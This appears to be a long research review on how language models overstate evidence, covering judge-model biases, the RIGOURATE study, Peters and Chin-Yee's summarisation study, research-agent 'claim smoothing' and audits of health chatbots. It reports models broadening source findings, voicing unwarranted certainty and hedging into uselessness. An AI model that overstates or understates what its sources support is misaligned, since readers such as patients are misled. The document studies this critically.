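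A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts every time but favoured answers because of their position in the pair. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the same position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Position bias can't affect a judge that sees one claim at a time, but other consistent biases could.

A judge's bias against hedges would be especially damaging here. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had marked as correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers without the hedges but only 48% with them. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell only from 95% to 92%, and human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct. These judge models are old, and the larger one was barely affected, so current models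 may have little of this bias. A simple test is to give a judge the same claim with and without a hedge and check that its verdict on scope stays the same.

Mohammadi's study comes closest to testing judges on this task. Under its rules, an answer fails if it strengthens the source, such as by changing "most" to "all" or "may" to "will". In one case, the source said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model answered with a flat "no". Mohammadi hand-labelled three batches of 30 answer parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the hand labels and the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.89 in the first batch, before the rules had a category for added or strengthened claims. It fell to 0.45 when that category was introduced. With clearer rules and new answers, kappa was 0.52 for one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.61 for a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of the disagreements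 were due to Mohammadi's own mistakes.

Changing the judge also changed the results. When the models were told to stick to the material, Haiku found added or strengthened claims in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Sonnet found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. For answers written without that instruction, Haiku rated itself more accurate overall than Llama, while Sonnet found no clear difference between the two. This was a pilot with one human labeller, and both judges came from the same company. Even so, ranking models by unsupported absolutes would need at least two judges, preferably from different companies, and a human check of each.

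### RIGOURATE

The most developed automatic measure of overstatement applies to papers written by people. In *RIGOURATE* (January 2026), James, Xiao and colleagues examined whether the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction go further than the evidence in the rest of the paper. They collected 872 papers with public peer reviews, submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. To avoid disputed cases, they kept only papers that all reviewers had given the same overall score.

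Eight language models voted on whether each sentence of a paper's abstract and introduction was an original claim central to the paper, which produced 10,641 claims. For each claim, they then listed the numbered sentences of the main text that supported it. The five models that could read images also judged the figures and tables. In small samples that the researchers checked by hand, the models were right on over 98% of the claims and over 91% of the evidence.

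The same models then gave every claim a score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Each model scored the claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer review, because reviewers often point out where evidence is thin. Reading a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average, but most of the lowest scores rose and most of the highest fell. For the claims used in testing, the final score is the average of these ratings. Two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 claims each, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.62).

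James and colleagues used the data to train smaller models to find evidence and to score overstatement. For finding evidence, they measured how close a model came to ranking all the supporting passages above the rest, where 100 is perfect. The best model improved from 45.9 to 54.2. For scoring overstatement, they used a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. Training on text raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.32 to 0.53, and adding figures and tables raised it to 0.58. The best models not trained on this data, some of them much larger, reached 0.49.

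The trained model's scores also change with wording when the evidence stays the same. The researchers wrote several versions of a claim from a paper about how training changes a model's internal representations of sentences. A version with the phrase "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version that described the effect as "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1.

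The first of those sentences contains no "all" or "always" but overstates the kind of evidence that exists. The score doesn't distinguish this from a claim that covers too many cases. An analysis of wording comes closer to counting absolutes. Claims with higher scores contained more words of complete extent, such as "fully" and "completely", more words of certainty, such as "will" and "guaranteed", and more "precise or absolute quantification". That last category combines exact figures such as "62%" with absolutes such as "all", which have very different meanings.

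The scale also has no value for understatement, so a claim far weaker than its evidence should score close to 0. Because models supplied the training scores, a trained model could reproduce their biases and still do well on the test, and the human check was too small to rule that out. The researchers recommend treating a high score as a reason for human review, and they expect the method to need changes for other fields. To count absolutes in chatbot answers, a researcher could reuse the evidence retrieval but would also have to record quantifiers and penalize excessive caution.

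### The source text, the whole evidence or an expert

RIGOURATE compares each claim with the paper that makes it. Studies of model summaries usually do something similar, including the one by Peters and Chin-Yee described in the next section. With this standard, anyone can check a verdict by reading the source. But it measures fidelity, so a faithful summary of an overstated paper passes. If a paper about adults aged 30 to 60 concludes that a drug "works at every age", a model that repeats the sentence has made no error by this standard. Conversely, a model might write "adults" where the paper says "women" because it has learned from other trials that the result holds for men. Mohammadi counts a claim that goes beyond the source as an error even when it is true.

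Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't supply a source, so the natural standard for judging the answer is the whole body of evidence. For medical treatments, a systematic review with GRADE ratings summarizes this evidence well. Many other questions have no such review, so the verdict depends on where the researcher looks. Abu Ahmad and colleagues checked the same model-written paragraphs with two automatic tools. One compared claims with the full text of the survey paper the topic came from, and the other compared them with recent Google results. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.22. The researchers attribute this mostly to the difference in sources, though the tools also calculate their scores differently.

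Experts can judge claims that no review covers, and they know things that papers leave out, such as whether a mechanism makes exceptions impossible. But they disagree with each other, and their verdicts are harder for an outsider to check. They may also read a sentence differently from the person who asked the question. A cardiologist may automatically add "on average" to "statins reduce heart attacks" and see nothing wrong with it, while a patient takes it as a promise. *Generics in science communication* tests for such differences by having laypeople, scientists and two language models rate how widely the same conclusions apply. Explicit absolutes leave less room for these differences, because readers have little reason to add "on average" to "all patients". Experts may therefore be a safer standard for absolutes than for generics, provided they write down the exceptions they have in mind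 when they call an absolute unsupported.

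## How often do models broaden the research findings they summarise?

In the largest study of this question, models broadened the findings of 5% to 73% of the research abstracts they summarised, depending on the model and its instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts. They classed a summary as overgeneralised if its conclusion was broader than the one in the source, whether or not the evidence supported it. They did not count uses of "all", "never" or other absolutes.

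They used 100 abstracts from four medical journals, including *The Lancet*, 100 from four journals that cover a wider range of subjects, including *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. They began with four models in early 2024 and added six newer ones in March 2025. They gave some models three prompts (the instructions that come with the text). The first only asked for a summary. The second added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

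### What counted as broader

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes, one of which was a shift to a generic claim. For example, one abstract reported that disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs". In ChatGPT-4's summary, disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change", which turns a finding about the participants into a claim about people in general.

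Models also broadened findings by changing the past tense to the present. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about coffee drinkers in general.

The third was a shift from describing results to recommending an action. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" to prevent further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". Such shifts were rare. With the simple prompt, the four older models made them in at most 3% of summaries.

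A text counted as "generalised" if its results included a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, probably because a verb's tense is easy to identify.

### Results for the ten models

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. The table shows what percentage of each model's summaries of those abstracts had one.

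| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the 20% of abstracts that were already generalised from each figure to get a model's overall rate of overgeneralisation, which reaches 73% for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. That rate understates how often the model broadened a restricted conclusion, because only 80 of the 100 abstracts had one and it broadened 73 of them.

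Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalise. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. ChatGPT-4.5 is counted among the six, but its p-value of 0.047 misses the threshold of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set to allow for running several analyses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not among the six, but it generalised almost as often as ChatGPT-4.5 (40% against 41%) and twice as often as the abstracts. In a sample of 100 abstracts, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that a model is faithful.

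The study's odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of likelihood. Generalised conclusions appeared in 20% of the medical abstracts and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries with the simple prompt, so the summaries were about four and a half times as likely to contain one. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds were 20 to 80 (0.25) for the abstracts and 89 to 11 (about 8.1) for the summaries, which gives an odds ratio of 32. The study's own estimate is 39 because it takes other factors into account.

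The results also depend heavily on the journals. Of the 100 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and the other two wide-ranging journals, 88 were already generalised. The paper reports results on these abstracts only for the four older models. With the simple prompt, each of them generalised in 83 to 91 of its summaries, so on average they hardly broadened the abstracts. The high rates in the table come from medical journals, whose abstracts usually report results in the past tense.

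### Prompts, temperature and expert summaries

Overall, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 87%, while LLaMA 3.3's, which had little room to rise, went from 89% to 93%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the accuracy prompt, turning 8 restricted abstracts into generalised summaries instead of 14, though the difference could be due to chance. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

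Temperature had a larger effect. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. If half of all summaries were generalised at 0.7, about 19% would be at 0. Most people who use a chatbot can't change this setting, and summaries from the public chatbots did not differ significantly from those at 0.7.

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by medical experts, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not contain generalised conclusions significantly more often than the articles did, but the models' summaries did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). For example, if the experts had generalised in 30% of their summaries, this ratio would mean that the models generalised in about two thirds of theirs.

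The overall odds ratio of 4.85 combines models that behaved very differently. The odds ratio against the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for DeepSeek, and the comparison included no Claude models. The experts were also writing for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so the same models might compare better with those offices.

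### How much depends on tense

The change of tense matters more to these figures than a reader would expect from the three categories. The paper breaks down the older models' results by type of change, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised exactly equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present.

This is because Peters and Chin-Yee define generics as present-tense statements, and recommendations are also in the present tense. A summary that reported all its results in the past tense could therefore never count as generalised. Shifts to a generic were more common than shifts of tense (51 against 41 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 summaries with the simple prompt), but shifts to a generic affected the total only if the abstract had no present-tense result already.

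Some of these changes look harmless. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers. DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with a lower incidence "in adults with obesity". The example is listed as a shift to a generic, although the population is the same. GRADE, the rating system described earlier, recommends the same present-tense form, "X reduces the outcome", for high-certainty evidence. A single study rarely justifies that wording, but a reader who already knows that other trials agree would not be misled.

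Other changes lose information that a doctor would need. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. That description omits the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it adds a claim about safety. The coding puts this summary in the same category as DeepSeek's.

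The results also can't show how often summaries use absolutes such as "always" and "all", or even the maximum rate. "The drug helps patients" and "the drug always helps patients" both count as generalised. "All patients improved" would count as restricted because it has a quantifier and is in the past tense, even if only 62% of patients in the trial improved.

Some summaries contained absolutes. One abstract reported that among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every further healthy choice cuts the risk significantly, "regardless of weight status or genetic predisposition". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense. The summary also turns an association into a cause, and "regardless of" rules out exceptions for weight or genes.

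### Is the abstract the right standard?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the abstracts' own claims were justified. They accept that some broad conclusions are warranted, and that the public wants to know what results mean for people outside the study. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the claims in the text, and that researchers may have kept a conclusion narrow because they lacked evidence for a broader one. They apply this to hedged summaries too, because words such as "may" or "suggests", which appeared in many of the broader claims, do not narrow a claim's scope.

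The main objection is that what counts as an error depends on the summary's purpose. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and that researchers routinely draw broader conclusions in their discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to do some of this interpretation. On this view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but it cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

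This is a good objection to counting every change of tense as an error. It is less convincing for the dulaglutide summary, because few readers would want a summary to leave out that the trial lasted only 26 weeks. The results with the accuracy prompt also weaken the objection, because that prompt made the purpose explicit and most of the models tested with it still moved further from the original. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalising can seem benign or even helpful until it turns out to have changed the meaning of the research.

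Abstracts are also less reliably cautious than Grawitch suggests. Most of the medical abstracts were cautious, but 88% of the others already had generalised conclusions. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. That study used one model and one publisher's journals, and it concerns the strength of findings rather than their scope.

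Medical abstracts can also contain spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) gave models pairs of abstracts, one with spin and one without, and asked how beneficial the treatment was. The spin generally influenced the models more than it influenced human experts. A model that faithfully repeated an abstract's spin would still pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

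Peters says in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that many of the original texts had no problematic generalisations and that the summaries introduced them. Exaggeration inherited from the originals therefore can't explain the main result.

### Have newer models become worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, but their evidence was mixed. With the simple prompt, the share of generalised summaries rose from 51% for LLaMA 2 to 89% for LLaMA 3.3. It also rose with each version of Claude, from 19% to 31% to 40%. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41% for ChatGPT-4.5, the newest of them. Newer versions have since replaced all ten models in the study.

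Part of the rise could come from how the researchers accessed the models. The table's figures for the older models come from tests through a programming interface, while most of the newer models were public chatbots with undisclosed settings. The tests on full articles partly address this concern because they include both ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o as public chatbots. The odds of a generalised conclusion were between 4.5 and 9 times as high in ChatGPT-4's summaries as in the articles, across three rounds, and 24 times as high in ChatGPT-4o's.

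No published study appears to have repeated this coding on 2026 models. Grawitch ran the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear, though Grawitch calls this only an anecdote. *Generics in science communication* advises caution about using ChatGPT-5 to summarise science, but it bases this advice on how the model rated generics rather than on any summaries the model wrote.

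*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of recent models, but it uses a harder task, in which systems search the web and write long reports with citations. It looks for "smoothing", which means drawing a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than those documents as a whole justify. One automated agent searches every cited document for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model then compares the conclusion with the evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. These are the results for the largest of the paper's four sets of questions.

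| System | Conclusions with material smoothing (3 or higher) | Severe smoothing (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The percentages may be too high. In a check of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material smoothing. Also, many of the examples come from machine learning, where broad claims are about methods rather than people.

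The score combines scope with other faults. In one example of what Singha Roy and colleagues call scope expansion, a report claimed that a family of image-recognition models needs far fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is less prone to overfitting. The evidence showed advantages only in particular comparisons, and these models are often as large as their rivals or larger. They list conclusive wording as a separate pattern, giving the example of a report that claimed a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem it only reduces. Gemini's reports often turned a strong result into a universal or final conclusion. This is close to the use of absolutes, but the study doesn't count absolutes separately.

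Part of the problem is that the systems open few of the documents they cite. On these questions, Luna opened 19% and Sonnet 5 only 2%, and they relied on search results for the rest. Supplying the full documents, together with instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence, cut material smoothing from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Peters and Chin-Yee's models were also given the text, yet most did worse when told to avoid inaccuracies. That effect may therefore be specific to their prompt or their models.

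Peters and Chin-Yee's temperature result may not carry over to certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single scientific findings and had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain. Setting the temperature to 0 led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. In the same tests, LLaMA 3.3, which did worst at preserving the scope of claims in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, made findings sound less certain about as often as more certain. A model that broadens claims does not necessarily make them sound more certain.

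Belem and colleagues also found no consistent trend from smaller to larger models. When models rewrote findings as news, the share of findings that became more certain fell from 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 32% for the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7, but stayed at about 50% for two Gemini models.

The reported worsening in scope has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted. In 2026, models still often state stronger conclusions than their sources justify, but the ranking of companies' models has not been consistent across tasks. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but in Singha Roy and colleagues' study both Claude systems overstated their sources more often than the two GPT systems did.

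## How do models state the evidence when people ask about health?

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't give it a paper to summarise, so the model answers mainly from what it learned in training and has to judge for itself how strong the evidence is. In April 2026 the journal *BMJ Open* published an audit of such answers, led by Nicholas Tiller. His team put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok), ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers and found 49.6% of the 250 problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, says the answers were "consistently expressed with confidence and certainty", with few caveats, and that the chatbots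 refused only two questions.

The team wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) gives two examples, "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" The second question assumes that raw milk has health benefits, so an answer that only names an amount is wrong. Questions like this probably produce more errors than neutral ones. The team also tested the free versions available in February 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, accepts both points but replies that most people use the free versions and don't word their questions carefully.

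Experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions as highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions, which usually had one correct answer. Open-ended questions typically asked for a list, and a chatbot asked to list treatments has many chances to include a bad one.

### Wrong answers and overconfident answers

The 49.6% is the share of answers that experts called problematic, meaning the answers could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or to an ineffective treatment. It doesn't measure overconfidence or the use of absolutes. "Raw milk may strengthen your immune system" would count as problematic despite its "may". "Raw milk always makes people ill" is an unsupported absolute, but it might not count, because believing it would harm nobody.

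Some answers did badly because they claimed too little. The experts looked for false balance, or presenting unscientific claims as if they had as much support as scientific ones. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Grok's answer about COVID-19 vaccines made it seem as though there was a debate, although scientists agree that the vaccines help protect against severe illness and death.

Newer models do better on at least one of the audit's topics. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths in two framings, one written as if by a convinced believer. Every model rejected every myth. But the 2025 chatbots in the audit already did best on vaccines, so this is weak evidence of progress in nutrition or athletic performance, where they did worst.

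Models overstate in a different way when they diagnose a single patient. In a study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers gave 21 models 29 realistic cases in stages. Eickhoff reports that with only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy rose above 90% once they had examination findings and laboratory results. The researchers concluded that doctors keep several possibilities open while models "collapse prematurely into single answers". If a model names one illness when five are possible, the patient can take it to be the only possibility even if the model doesn't say "only".

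### Why "see a doctor" does not state uncertainty

The audit's finding of "few caveats" seems to conflict with its own count, in which 179 of 250 answers (72%) had a caveat or disclaimer recommending a medical expert. Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open*, gives the number for each chatbot out of 50 answers: 44 for Gemini, 38 for DeepSeek, 37 for Grok, 32 for Meta AI and 28 for ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that the chatbots often told people to consult a professional but rarely told them which claims were doubtful.

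A chatbot can attach "see a doctor" to a claim backed by fifty trials or to one backed by none, so the reader can't use the advice to judge the evidence. A statement of uncertainty identifies the doubtful claim and preferably explains the doubt, as in "only two small trials have tested this, and their results conflict". The advice also helps only with doubt about the patient. A doctor can find out whether someone's chest pain comes from the heart, but can't find out at an appointment whether an untested supplement works.

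Meta AI gave the audit's only two refusals, and neither stated uncertainty about the evidence. It declined to recommend anabolic steroids for building muscle because it could not give information on illegal use of substances, and it answered a question about alternatives to chemotherapy by suggesting a medical professional. Tiller considered both responses responsible. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. Readers can't judge the strength of the evidence from that disclaimer either, because it concerns only the model's limits.

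Disclaimers may not make people much more careful. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot exchanges about problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the answers had a disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose". The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its answer was worded tentatively. They trusted inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% of them still judged each of the five inaccurate answers to be accurate.

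The survey was exploratory. Denecke and Gabarron did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so what looks like an effect of one could be due to another. They also judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without a clinician. The disclaimers they quote are all of the "see a doctor" kind. The survey did not test a sentence explaining what is missing from the evidence, which might work better.

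### The same question at three strengths

How tentative an answer should be depends on the question. In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, Ben McNeil gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of an established claim, backed by decades of consistent research. His example of an early claim, backed by only a few small studies, is that microplastics in the arteries raise the risk of a heart attack. The invented answers below show how a model could overstate, fairly state or understate each claim.

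| Answer | Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Do microplastics in the arteries raise the risk of a heart attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Yes. Everyone who smokes gets lung cancer. | Yes. They raise everyone's risk, at any dose. |
| Right strength | Yes. Smoking causes lung cancer and greatly raises the risk, though most smokers never develop it. | Nobody knows yet. A few small studies suggest a link, but that is too little to show that the plastic is the cause. |
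| Hedged into uselessness | It may play a role, but everyone is different. Ask your doctor. | It may play a role, but everyone is different. Ask your doctor. |

Decades of research have shown that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, so a model can answer with a plain "yes" when asked whether smoking causes it. The same research doesn't support saying that everyone who smokes gets lung cancer, since a great many smokers do not. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a generic, a general claim that allows exceptions, and it is accurate without a hedge. Adding "may" would understate one of the best-supported findings in medicine.

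On microplastics, a model mainly needs to express the right level of confidence, but adding "may" to an absolute answer would still leave it too broad. An absolute "no" would be just as unsupported. "Nobody knows yet" is also an absolute claim, about what researchers know, so a model should say it only if it has good reason to think that no adequate study exists.

The two useless answers are identical and hard to prove wrong. Someone who asked both questions would think that smoking and microplastics were about equally suspect.

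A benchmark that always rewarded or always punished hedging would therefore push models in the wrong direction on one of these questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, avoids this by using criteria specific to each case. Such criteria could penalize an answer to the smoking question that called the link uncertain, and reward an answer to the microplastics question that said the research is at an early stage. An answer that said nothing specific about the evidence would do badly on both.

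HealthBench is also one of the sources for a scoring scheme that Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*. They score factual accuracy and the handling of uncertainty separately, each from 1 to 5, so an answer can lose marks for one but not the other. The audit's single rating of "problematic" does not separate the two. Under the scheme's accuracy rules, a model may go beyond the stated facts of a case if the inference is medically defensible and suitably qualified. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether raters using the scheme agree, and someone still has to decide how much uncertainty the right answer to each case should express.

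### Putting a known risk into words

In the audit, chatbots had to judge the evidence and then describe it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the second step by giving nine models the numbers and asking them to describe the evidence in words.

The researchers asked about likelihood and uncertainty separately. If a drug gives 10% of patients a rash, "unlikely" is a fair description whether the 10% comes from 20 patients or 20,000, but the figure from 20 patients is much less certain. The researchers simulated a prediction system that produces 100 estimates of the same risk, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The centre of these estimates shows how likely the event is, and their spread shows how uncertain the prediction is. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and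 one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

The lists covered ten levels of likelihood and ten levels of uncertainty, in every combination. The researchers presented them in six contexts, two of them medical: a patient's chance of having cancer and the chance of a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller. They repeated every test ten times at each of ten temperatures.

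To score a model, they compared cases that it had described with different phrases. A pair of cases counts as 1 if the stronger phrase went with the higher number, 0.5 if the numbers were equal and 0 if they were the wrong way round. The researchers averaged these values and then reduced the result if the model had left some phrases unused. In one version of the score, the reduction works like this:

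score = average over pairs × log(phrases used) / log(phrases available)

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same case. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the phrases with the probabilities experts attach to them. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, while the other models' were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than they were. Errors that large could easily frighten a patient.

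For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" almost regardless of the numbers, rather than exaggerating. Telling them the exact centre and concentration of each list did not help, so the researchers conclude that the models have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the statistics.

That conclusion may be too harsh, because the score heavily penalises a narrow vocabulary. Under the formula above, a model that used only two of the seven phrases, but never in the wrong order, would score log 2 / log 7, or 0.36. The lists also varied less than the phrases did. For an event with a roughly even chance, about 95% of the estimates fell within 14 percentage points of the centre at the highest level of uncertainty, and within about 3 points at the lowest. A model shown one list at a time has no information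 that 14 points is the widest spread in the study, so "somewhat certain" seems a reasonable description of it. When the researchers scored the same choices against the spread of each distribution, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. They acknowledge that some of the models' caution may be appropriate.

The study also can't show how readily models use absolutes, because its lists contained none. "Completely certain" expresses confidence, and even "virtually certain" allows an exception. The results do suggest that a strong model can choose a fitting word for a probability it is given. People who ask a chatbot about raw milk don't give it one, which may be why the audit's experts found confident answers while Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found hesitant ones.

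### Do chatbots ever answer "we don't know"?

In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (November 2026), McNeil argued that AI almost never gives this answer to health questions, although it would often be the honest one. McNeil founded Metafact, a fact-checking business, in 2018, so he has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable on health. He bases this argument on two sets of figures.

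In a random sample of Cochrane reviews covering 1,567 treatments and other interventions, only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome. Certainty was moderate for 30%, low for 34% and very low for 24%. McNeil concludes that what models say differs from what the evidence supports for "the other 90% of health knowledge".

This overstates what the figures show. They come from the GRADE rating system, in which only the lowest level comes close to "we don't know", so that answer would be right for about a quarter of these interventions. Reviewers also tend to study treatments whose value is in question, so the sample probably makes health knowledge as a whole look less settled than it is.

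McNeil's evidence about chatbots is the *BMJ Open* audit, which recorded two refusals in 250 questions. But as he says, every question in the audit had a clear answer based on evidence, so "We don't know" would have been a mistake in reply to a question like "Does 5G cause cancer?" Refusals are also the wrong thing to count, because a chatbot can say that nobody has tested a treatment while still answering the question fully.

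The audit supports a narrower version of McNeil's argument. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds of those on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, where McNeil describes the research as patchy and the online discussion as loud. If the chatbots sounded equally sure on all five topics, as the audit's general description of their tone suggests, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Tiller, who led the study, also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "unbelievably infrequent" for a chatbot to admit that it did not know something or to challenge the question. His impression fits McNeil's claim, but it isn't a measured rate.

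McNeil doubts that today's models would do better but offers no test of them. To test his claim, a researcher could mix questions that systematic reviews have rated very uncertain with settled ones, then count how often "we don't know" appears in a model's answers to each group.

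## How do models handle findings about crime and social behaviour?

People often state findings about crime as absolutes. Four well-known examples are that nothing works to rehabilitate offenders, that arrest always deters domestic violence, that policing hot spots only moves crime elsewhere, and that offending follows the same age pattern everywhere. Researchers have tested all four claims, so readers can compare each one with the evidence.

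### "Nothing works"

In 1966 a New York State committee hired Robert Martinson and his colleagues to find out which methods of rehabilitation had succeeded. They searched for English-language reports on rehabilitation from 1945 to 1967 and kept 231 studies that met their standards, which included having a comparison group. Martinson published their findings in 1974 in the article *What Works?*. Ryan (1975) summarised the article for the White House in *Prison Reform*.

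Martinson concluded that, with "few and isolated exceptions", the programmes had no appreciable effect on reoffending. Towards the end of the article, he asked whether nothing works and answered that the team had found some successes, but no pattern showing that any particular method was effective. He also thought that some programmes might be working and that the research was too poor to detect it. Ryan's one-page memo kept the exceptions: "There were instances of success, but no clear pattern." The slogan "nothing works" leaves out the exceptions, so a single effective programme would refute it.

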